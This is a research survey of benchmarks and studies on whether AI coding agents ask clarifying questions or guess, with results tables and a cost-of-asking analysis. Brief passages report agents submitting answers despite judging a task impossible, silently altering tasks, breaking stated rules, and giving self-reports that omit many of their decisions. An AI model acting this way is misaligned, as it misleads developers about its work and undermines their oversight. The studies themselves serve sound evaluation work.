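| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% → 48% | 88% → 85% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% → 52% | 88% → 74% | 89% → 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% → 35% | 82% → 91% | 94% → 86% |

Guessing does no harm in the benign cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 35 without help, so *p* was effectively zero and any question would have wasted the developer's time. One benign variant of an office task cut "new grad software engineer" from a request for a job description, and the agents still wrote the right description. In the export task from the first section, the missing format would be a benign gap if every other export in the project produced an Excel file.

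GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its coding runs, although only 31% of those runs involved a critical gap. So in at least half of all its runs, it asked about a task it could solve within three attempts anyway. However, pass@3 overstates how well guessing works on the divergent gaps, because a developer who runs the agent once may get one of the failures.

The small differences in the table mean little, because Gemini 3 Flash's scores moved by up to nine points between the two conditions even though it asked no questions. The classes also depend on the agent, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the "critical" variants without help. GPT-5.2 scored exactly 0% and 100%, which suggests that its own runs were used to classify the variants. If so, some of its 71-point gain is due to chance, because tasks chosen for its failures would include some that it could solve on another try without help.

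### How much each question gains

Pu and colleagues also divided the gain in pass@3 by the number of questions asked. On the 100 MCP-Atlas variants, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more tasks when they could ask questions. Over three attempts at every task, GPT-5.2 asked about 500 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186. That is roughly 16 questions per extra task solved for GPT-5.2 and six for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

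The researchers varied how busy they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 the user was, and this changed the share of checkpoints it passed. With no one to ask, it passed 39.3%.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working nearby and available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

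The first 124 questions added 16.7 points, the next 62 added 6.6, and the 80 after that added 2.3. A short note in the prompt therefore removed many of the least useful questions, though the "busy executive" version also removed some useful ones.

### Gaps that leave no sign

Pu and colleagues excluded cases where removing a detail left a different but valid task, which they labelled a "new task". For example, cutting "between the age of 18–34" from a request to find users leaves a request to find all users, and an agent that does so has completed the task as written. Excluding these cases makes sense for a benchmark, but a developer who forgot to type the age range would still get the wrong list, with nothing to suggest a mistake.

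Agents also fail more often when their instructions are incomplete. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 computer tasks such as setting directory permissions. It blurred or removed the goal, the context (such as which data source to trust) or the constraints on what the agent could touch. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, 19.4% when the context was missing and 12.5% when the goal was missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that sensibly stopped to ask counted as a failure. If those runs had succeeded at the agent's full-instruction rate, the success rates would have been 29.1% with missing context and 36.6% with a missing goal, still far below 76.5%.

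When the constraints were missing, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, about as many as with full instructions. But they followed the rules in only 4.7% of runs, and none of those runs finished the task. Low compliance is partly a result of the test's design, which holds agents to rules that nobody told them. But the agents also rarely asked, and the same adjustment raises success only from zero to 3.2%. Unlike an agent that doesn't know what to produce, one that can finish the job without knowing a rule has no obvious reason to ask, so developers need to state rules in advance.

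Huang and colleagues found that missing information did more harm than ambiguous information. Pu and colleagues found the opposite in trials on office tasks, where replacing a detail with a vague phrase cut pass@3 to 19.2%, compared with 29.6% for deleting it. Their vague phrases may have offered less help than Huang and colleagues' ambiguous requests. "A specific shade of blue" rules out most colours but doesn't identify the right one, whereas some of the ambiguous requests listed the possible outcomes.

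### Rework that nobody has timed

All these experiments measure whether a run succeeds. A failure counts the same whether the developer can fix it in a minute or needs two days, so the results can't be used to estimate *L*. No published study appears to have timed the rework that follows a wrong assumption. The closest evidence comes from records of real work.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for places where a developer objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 27% of these episodes the agent had misread the developer's intent, and 44% of those misreadings (about 12% of all episodes) followed an underspecified request. In one of these, the developer wanted page-by-page navigation and the agent built an endlessly scrolling list.

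Most episodes (90.5%) only wasted effort and reduced trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that wasn't. The study counts episodes, not hours, and misses any mistake a developer fixed without comment. In the largest group (38%), the agent broke a rule the developer had stated, and asking more questions would have prevented few of those episodes.

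*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured discarded code in almost 18,000 sessions. Of the code that agents produced, only 59.4% reached a commit, a saved change to the project. People deleted about 30%, and agents overwrote about 8%, typically after the user objected. The discarded share is a rough upper limit on the code wasted by wrong guesses, because people also delete code that has bugs or that they no longer want. It doesn't measure lost time, since a person may spend an hour discovering that a version is wrong and then delete it in seconds.

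One project log comes closer to measuring time. *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) covers about 65 active hours and 317 messages from the developer. Of these messages, 57 corrected the agent and eight involved rework. If every message accounted for an equal share of the time, corrections would have taken about 12 hours and rework under two. That assumption is crude, and the figures come from a single project.

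Surveys don't measure rework separately either. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked engineers to estimate how many hours agents had saved or lost them in the past week. When they described agent use that produced little value, 21% mentioned the effort of prompting and steering, and 18% mentioned the effort of checking the output. Neither figure shows how much of that effort went into undoing wrong guesses.

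*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes the missing experiment, which would compare agents that always ask, never ask, ask when unsure, or ask when the risk is high. It would record rework and the effort of checking as well as success. The paper's formula for the value of a question, *pL* − *c*, leaves out *q*, so it would overrate questions that users can't answer.

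## Whether agents recognise that they need to ask

Asking a question can help only if the agent realises that something is missing. In ordinary work nobody tells it, and the gap is often harder to see than in the shortened issues that Vijayvargiya and colleagues used to test whether agents notice missing information. Agents under-ask when they guess at something they should have checked, and over-ask when they take up the developer's time with questions that don't matter or that they could answer from the project itself.

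### Planting gaps that guessing can't fill

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI measured both errors in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 questions from BIRD, which an agent answers by writing database queries in SQL. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. Some gaps are missing facts, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others are ambiguous phrases, such as "countries in the Middle East", or contradictory instructions.

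Most of the gaps become visible only once the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it had the task descriptions and a way to ask questions without database access.

The agent asks questions through a tool called `ask_human`, which uses a language model to compare each question with the list of planted gaps. If a question targets a gap, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". The tool rejects broad questions and fills at most one gap at a time, so agents might do somewhat better with a helpful colleague.

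The tasks are built so that guessing fails. Annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries or port 8080, and any whose answer was in the project. The researchers then kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without the tool, and if at least one model did well when given all the answers. In the rule *pqL* > *c*, this puts *p* close to 1 for every gap. The format of the export button would probably not have qualified, because an agent that picks CSV is often right. HiL-Bench measures whether agents recognise a gap they can't fill themselves, not how often ordinary work contains one.

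### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

Three numbers describe an agent's questions:

- precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked
- recall = gaps the agent asked about ÷ all gaps in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Low recall indicates under-asking, and low precision indicates over-asking. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower value. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which identify different gaps. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.80 × 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%. If the agent had found the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

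Ask-F1 does not account for *L*, the loss from a wrong guess. An agent that asks one relevant question and guesses at the other four gaps scores 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that asks 50 questions. Many developers would prefer the 50 questions if a wrong guess could waste two days. The benchmark therefore also reports pass@3, and an agent has to fill every gap to pass a task.

### Results for the first models

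| Task type | Model | Pass@3, all facts given | Pass@3, deciding when to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
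| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best pass rate on both software and SQL tasks, but its pass rate on software still fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. (The paper's text gives slightly different best results from its table, at 12% for software and 38% for SQL.) The pass rates exaggerate the problem a little, because an agent that caught each gap 80% of the time would catch all four gaps in a typical task in only 41% of runs. But recall was also poor, as no model asked about much more than a third of the gaps on software tasks.

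The GPT models asked too few questions, averaging fewer than two per task, and more than half of those were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked too many on SQL tasks, at 6.6 per task, but only 2.7 on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked too many questions on software tasks, averaging 4.7 per task with about a quarter of them relevant, and still missed two-thirds of the gaps.

Trinh and colleagues think gaps are harder to notice in software because models have seen so much general engineering practice that a common default looks like an answer. Some agents also changed the task without noticing. GPT-5.4, asked to find mentorship badges in a database, dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Agents that noticed a gap didn't always ask about it. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway.

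### Newer models ask better

These results are now out of date. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT 6 Astra scored 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0%. The scores appear to be pass@3 over both kinds of task.

Some of the rise since the paper comes from a change in the scoring or the test setup, which the page doesn't explain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the paper and 38.3% in the ranking, while GPT-5.4's score hardly changed. Comparing models within the ranking avoids this problem, and the improvement is still large, from 38.3% for Opus 4.6 to 77.3% for Fable 5.2. The improvement was not steady. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 scored 38.3%, 41.7% and 35.3%, with margins of error of nearly six points, and then Opus 5 scored 57.0%.

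The researchers chose tasks that the top models of the time could pass about 85% of the time when given every fact. The best agents now come fairly close to that level while having to notice for themselves what is missing. However, 200 of the 300 tasks are public, and developers may have trained models on them or on similar ones. Pass@3 also doesn't penalise needless questions. On the planning tasks in Ask2Decide, recent models learned relevant facts only slightly more often than irrelevant ones, so models may well still ask too much even if they no longer ask too little.

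### Better coders are not reliably better at asking

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two abilities directly. The researchers took 419 programming-contest problems and deleted one to three details from each, such as how to break ties or whether a range includes its endpoints. At every turn, the model had to either ask one question or write the final program.

The researchers scored the questions with a measure they call TKQR, which gives more credit to relevant questions asked early. A relevant question earns 1 point on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. They divide the total by the most that the agent could have earned. If a problem has two gaps and the agent asks an irrelevant question, then a relevant one, and stops, its TKQR is 0.63/1.63, or 0.39.

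| Model | Programs that pass, complete problem | Programs that pass, gaps and questions | TKQR | Questions per problem (1.65 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 52.5% | 41.1% | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 50.0% | 34.3% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 39.1% | 0.30 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 27.7% | 0.07 | 0.46 |
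| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 29.8% | 0.29 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 27.2% | 0.22 | 1.26 |

The rows are ordered from the best coder to the worst, but TKQR does not follow that order. GPT-4o, the weakest coder, had about the same TKQR as GPT-5, the strongest. The correlation between the first column of figures and TKQR is about −0.2, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only seven rows. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) is a similar benchmark in which, for example, a user asks for a list to be "organized" without saying how. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.32 between models' single-turn and multi-turn scores on *ClarEval*.

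Reasoning didn't help either, although the evidence is thin. Fang and colleagues tested only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with and without it. With reasoning on, the model wrote slightly better programs from complete problems but asked slightly fewer questions, and it did worse on the problems with gaps. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly found that agents asked less as reasoning effort rose.

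*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on the same problems. GPT-5.5's programs passed more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro's (62.5% compared with 56.1%), but GPT-5.5 asked about only 15% of the gaps, while Gemini asked about 32%.

How often models asked depended heavily on the type of gap. Of the five models run without reasoning, three asked about every missing rule for rounding or precision, but none asked about more than one in eight missing rules for comparing items. Fang and colleagues also report that performance "degrades sharply" when a problem has several gaps, but most of this drop is expected even if a model finds each gap independently. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the gap in 27% of problems that had one, so it should find both in about 7% of problems that have two, close to the actual 8%.

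Some of the deleted details may not have needed a question. In one example, ClarifyCodeBench removed a sample answer showing that the program should extend ABC to ABCBA. The model produced a longer palindrome and failed. But the problem still asked for a "shortest palindrome", so the model had enough information and made a mistake. HiL-Bench's check that models fail without the answers would have caught cases like this, but ClarifyCodeBench has no such check. Its low recall figures therefore count some questions as missed that a good developer wouldn't ask.

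### Changing the instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to ask. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses, which have their own question tools. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 passed 3%. The agents rarely used the question tools, partly because some harnesses discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started implementing.

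The researchers then added an `ask_human` tool, guidance on when and how to ask, and warnings such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask". Codex went from 0.5 questions per run to 4.7, and its pass@3 rose to 53%. Under the same warnings, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per run and reached 12%. It responded better to a rule against treating patterns in the existing code as an answer. Its best result was 15%.

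That rule suits a benchmark in which the code never contains the answer, but in a real project it often does. An agent following the rule would have to ask about the export format even if every other export in the project were a CSV file. Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the experiment couldn't measure how many needless questions the new instructions would cause on complete tasks.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

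Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, split the work between two agents. The main agent explores the project and edits the code. The intent agent, which does no coding, reads the record of the main agent's work so far and judges whether the task lacks information. If it does, the system asks the user a question. The idea is that an agent busy with a solution will have trouble noticing that the solution rests on a guess.

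In the paper's tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed, a two-agent system resolved 69.4% of issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, which covers the paper's June revision, reports that an agent that couldn't ask resolved 54.8% and one given the full issue resolved 70.4%.

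The system asked questions on 344 of the 500 issues (68.8%), with about three questions per issue. It resolved 66.0% of those issues, while the agent that couldn't ask resolved about 44% of them, calculated by subtraction from the published totals. The system that asked therefore resolved roughly 74 more issues using 1,050 questions, or 14 questions per extra issue.

On the other 156 issues, the system resolved 76.9% without asking, and the agent that couldn't ask resolved 77.6%. These issues were clearly easier, so the intent agent was right to judge them less in need of clarification. The figures don't prove that questions would have been useless, which would require the success rate on the same issues with full information.

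How much the system asks depends heavily on the model. With Kimi K2.6, it resolved 69.4% of the issues, the same as with Claude, but it asked on 87% of the issues and averaged 8.7 questions, compared with three for Claude. A developer would have had to answer far more questions for the same result.

### Testing whether the answer changes the program

An older approach, *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), has a model write several programs from the same request, runs them on the same inputs, and asks a question if their outputs disagree. The trouble is that programs also disagree because of bugs. CONTRA starts from the question instead, and works in four steps:

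1. **Discovery.** The model lists as many possible questions as it can over several rounds, merges duplicates, and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. **Reading.** It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour. It also drops those that the request already settles, and has to cite the text that settles them.
3. **Running.** For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts if at least two of the three programs agree on it. The question survives if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input.
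4. **Selection.** It asks the surviving questions one at a time, up to five, and after each answer checks which of the others it still needs.

In the export task, CONTRA would keep the question "CSV or Excel?" because the two groups of programs would produce different files from the same orders. It would drop "Should the new function be called `exportOrders` or `downloadOrders`?" because the name doesn't change the file. This resembles the value-of-information rule that a question is worthless if every answer leads to the same action. But CONTRA estimates neither *p* nor *L*, so a trivial difference in output counts as much as a serious one.

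These are the averages for four models on ClarifyCodeBench. Precision here includes questions asked about 80 complete problems.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| *Ask or Assume?* | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| *ClarifyGPT* | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA found twice as many gaps as plain prompting, and its share of needless questions was no higher. The intent agent helped much less here than on GitHub issues, probably because a contest problem gives it no record of exploration to read. When Fang and colleagues removed CONTRA's steps one at a time with GPT-5-mini, precision fell from 36% to 28% without the step that runs test programs, and to 26% without the check for questions the request had already settled. That check takes much less computation because it needs no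 test programs.

Better questions barely improved the programs. With GPT-5.5, recall rose from 15% to 37%, but the share of programs that passed rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Precision and recall imply that CONTRA asked about 330 more questions than plain prompting and produced about nine more correct programs. That is about 37 questions for each additional correct program, which would take a developer three hours at five minutes a question. Most of the gaps CONTRA uncovered were probably ones GPT-5.5 already filled correctly without asking, perhaps in some cases because it had seen the original problems in training.

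Fang and colleagues also built a Claude Code plugin that applies the idea after the agent has finished. It lists the decisions the agent made on the developer's behalf, so the developer can review them without being interrupted. In a demonstration, the agent is asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Requests library. The agent reports success, and the plugin flags that Brotli needs a newer version of another library than the project requires, so some users won't get Brotli support.

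On 40 small tasks, the plugin listed 262 decisions, and the agent's own account left out 116 of them (44%). A reviewer would have to read six or seven decisions per task on average, which is a lot for a change to a single function. The researchers had labelled half of the tasks fully specified.

### Training agents to ask

Training can also teach models to ask. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (Wu, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a coding model on artificial examples of incomplete problems. The model then asked questions in 63.6% of its responses on a benchmark of problems that needed clarification. Its rate of good questions was 51.9%, more than double that of the comparison models.

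Trinh and colleagues trained a model on HiL-Bench with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that is rewarded. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received the share of gaps it had found, so finding three out of four added 0.75.

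With this reward, in a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points and one that misses loses 0.1. Asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of a hit is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. That is close to the earlier one-in-seven threshold for a 40-minute loss and a five-minute question. But the threshold is the same for every gap, whether a wrong guess would waste 40 minutes or two days.

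The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, separately on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Precision, recall and pass@3 all rose. Training on SQL tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. Every training task contained at least three gaps, so the model could have learned that asking questions usually helps. Testing it on tasks with no gaps would distinguish between these explanations.

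The reward also assumes that the person can answer. HiL-Bench's simulated user has the missing fact for every planted gap, so a relevant question always gets an answer. The training method in *Asking What Matters* considers both whether a question is relevant to the task and whether users can answer it.

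## When during a task an answer helps most

The loss from a wrong guess, *L*, also depends on when the answer arrives. If the developer says "Excel" before the agent has written anything, no work is lost, but if they say it after the agent has finished the CSV writer and its test, the agent has to redo both. However, if the agent asks too early, it may ask about things it would have found in the code a minute later.

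*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a run. It used 84 of the incomplete tasks that Pu and colleagues had built: 18 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, 36 tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas and 30 office tasks from TheAgentCompany. The agents couldn't ask questions; a message from the user supplied the missing detail partway through the run, for example "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

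The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions the same model took with full instructions. Agents also attempted every task in two other conditions, one with full instructions and one with no answer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 worked only on MCP-Atlas. With three attempts per condition, there were 6,048 runs in total.

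The missing details were of four kinds:

| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | In the export task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to deliver | The file should be an Excel workbook |
| Input | Which data, file or tool to use | The live orders are in the newer of two tables |
| Constraint | A rule or threshold to follow | Leave out cancelled orders |
| Context | Background knowledge or jargon | "Orders" includes unpaid quotes |

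### A limit on what a late answer can do

Gulati and colleagues expected some answers to lose their value faster than others. Their model sets an upper limit:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI(*t*) is the value of an answer that arrives at time *t*, and the commitment, *C*(*t*), is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing fact. Suppose an answer at the start would raise the success rate by 40 percentage points, so VOI(0) is 40. Once three-quarters of the actions have depended on a guess, *C*(*t*) is 0.75 and VOI(*t*) is at most 10. It may be lower, because reworking old code can introduce new errors.

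A missing goal affects almost everything the agent does, so the researchers predicted that commitment would build up quickly. A missing input affects only the steps that use the data, and the agent can often find it by exploring, so commitment should build up more slowly. An agent that learns of a constraint late may already have broken it.

The limit assumes that agents can't undo committed actions, which is true of sending an email but usually not of writing a file. The researchers also didn't measure *C* itself, only how often the agents succeeded.

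### Late answers still help with code

These are the pass@3 scores for most of the combinations. A pair is one task variant attempted by one model.

| Missing detail | Pairs | Full instructions | Answer at 10% of run | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 18 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use: input | 28 | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
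| Tool use: constraint | 23 | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Coding: goal | 21 | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Coding: input | 24 | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Coding: constraint | 31 | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Office: goal | 65 | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Office: input | 50 | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

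On the tool-use tasks, stating the goal 10% of the way through the run gave nearly the same score as full instructions. At 30%, only a quarter of that benefit remained, and at 70% there was none. On the coding tasks, stating the goal 90% of the way through still raised the score from 46% to 71%, about two-thirds of the gain from full instructions. By the formula, at most about a third of the agent's work was beyond repair by then.

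The tool-use tasks are short, at 6 to 20 actions, and usually have one right approach. In one of them, the user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", meaning CSV, but three models chose JSON. When the correction came halfway through, two of them had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format. A coding agent can edit its files again before it submits them, which is probably the main reason late answers helped more in coding tasks. However, some of the answers counted as late came at the start of the run. Coding runs with full instructions took between 1 and 121 actions, and for a task that took one action, all five messages arrived at that first action.

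The samples are small. The drop in the coding score for goals, from 86% to 71%, is a difference of three pairs out of 21, and an answer halfway through the run gave a lower score than one at 70%. The coding rows add up to 88 pairs, including 12 with missing context, but 18 variants and three models make only 54. The paper evidently counts tasks with two missing details more than once, although it describes each pair as counted once. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found a significant benefit over no answer only up to 30% of the run, and only for missing goals and constraints on outcome-critical tasks.

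### Are late answers worse than none?

Across the three benchmarks and all kinds of missing detail, there are 22 scores for answers given 70% or 90% of the way through a task. Twelve are above the score for no answer, four are equal to it and six are below it. All eight of the coding scores are above it. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer of any kind after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than never asking.

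Three of the six low scores fall short by one point. The largest shortfall, 20 points for missing context on tool-use tasks, is a difference of one pair out of five. The best evidence of harm is for inputs supplied 90% of the way through tool-use runs, where the score was 25% compared with 33%, a difference of about two pairs out of 28. A developer who realises halfway through a coding run that they forgot to mention something should therefore mention it.

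Messages to the agent should also state the missing fact. Gulati and colleagues' messages did this, but people often describe only what went wrong. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of feedback on 64 software and research tasks. After each submission, a simulated user who didn't know all the requirements reported a visible problem, such as a customer charged twice. Kimi K3 met every requirement on 75.0% of tasks when it had them all at the start, but on only 59.4% after four submissions with feedback in between. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 64.1% and 29.7%. Across eight leading models, 40% of the reported problems remained after two more submissions, although the same models met 84% of those requirements when they knew them from the start. In the most common failure, the agent fixed the reported case but missed the rule behind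 it.

### Wasted actions

Agents also waste more work when answers come late. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions an agent took before the answer arrived but didn't take in its run with full instructions. On coding tasks, the average rose from 0.7 actions for an answer at 10% to 4.3 at 30%, 5.0 at 50%, 8.3 at 70% and 10.4 at 90%. The wasted share of actions before the answer rose from zero to 21.7% on office tasks and from 38.4% to 52.9% on tool-use tasks.

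These are upper limits, because some of the extra actions were useful. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records will list the tables and look at their columns, and may find the right one. Ten wasted tool calls also matter little to the developer, unless the developer is waiting for the result or has to read what the agent produced.

### When models ask without a set time

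In a second study, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions and let them decide when to use it. Each model completed 100 sessions on seven office tasks that had details missing.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Questions in total | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 89 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 23 | 11% |
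| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | 0 | not given |

The instructions partly prompted these questions by warning that the task might be missing critical information and telling the models to use the tool to ask for it. Gemini 3 Flash still never asked.

The researchers conclude that the models asked about goals far too late, since answers about goals lost most of their value after 10% of a run. But that drop comes from the tool-use tasks. On office tasks, an answer about the goal made almost no difference at any point, with every score within four points of the score without an answer. Earlier questions might therefore not have helped in these sessions. Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench, but its ranking doesn't show whether they also ask earlier.

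The paper also reports that models largely agree on which tasks benefit from an early answer, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 on the office tasks. But the researchers correlated success scores, not the gain from answering early, so models that simply found the same tasks difficult would produce similar figures.

### Asking first or asking along the way

An agent could put all its questions at the start, or ask each one when it reaches the gap. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, compared the two on 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. In one version, the agent inspected the starting files, questioned a simulated client for as long as it liked, and then wrote the software without further help. In the other, it could alternate between asking and coding. These are the shares of projects that passed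 every test:

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions throughout | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Asking first did far better, even though an agent that could ask throughout was also free to ask everything first. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 projects passed only when the questions came first, and seven passed only with questions throughout. When Li and colleagues quizzed GLM-5.3 Flash about the requirements, it scored 73.2% after asking first and 50.9% after asking along the way. The researchers suggest that agents confuse old assumptions with new answers when they mix coding and questions. A simpler explanation is that agents ask less once they have started coding, and the paper doesn't compare how many requirements each version uncovered. Both models cost only about ten cents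 per project, and stronger models might cope better with asking as they code.

Models can have trouble using new information even within a single stretch of reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) inserted updates to a problem while models were reasoning about it, and performance generally fell more the later the update came. Some models generated doubts about the update and continued their original reasoning. But *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that successive messages usually helped agents navigating websites. Three Claude models succeeded about twice as often with three messages as with one. Each message added necessary information, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving it all at the start would have worked better.

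An agent can't ask every useful question at the start, because some gaps aren't yet apparent to it or the developer. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues studied, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. Many gaps in HiL-Bench become apparent only after the agent has explored the project. A long list of questions doesn't solve this, since *Asking What Matters* found that success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share that users could answer fell.

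An agent can infer some missing requirements without asking. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something necessary. By reading the project, an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. The best time for most questions is therefore probably after the agent has read the relevant code but before it edits anything. The better version of the Upwork experiment also used this order.

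King and Flanigan tried a compromise in *Dialogue SWE-Bench*. Their agent first lists the details it needs for the type of issue, then updates the list as it explores the code, makes changes and checks them. It had the highest average resolve rate and the lowest average cost of the agents they compared. In the export task, such a list might start with the file format and gain an entry for cancelled orders once the agent found a "status" column.

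### Planning before coding

A planning stage is a natural point for questions, but planning by itself has mixed effects. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by four older models on SWE-bench issues. The standard plan was a generic workflow: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. All four models resolved fewer issues without it, but a plan with a missing step could be worse than no plan. Repeating the plan every five steps improved results, probably because the original instructions lose influence as a run gets longer. An answer given at the start could lose influence in the same way, so it makes sense for the agent to write answers down and return to them.

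Stronger models gain less from planning. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task plan that they could update as they worked. The plan raised the success rate of weaker models. For stronger models, it barely changed accuracy and mainly cut costs by reducing repeated checks after an edit. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) likewise found no consistent improvement from instructing three GPT models to plan before coding.

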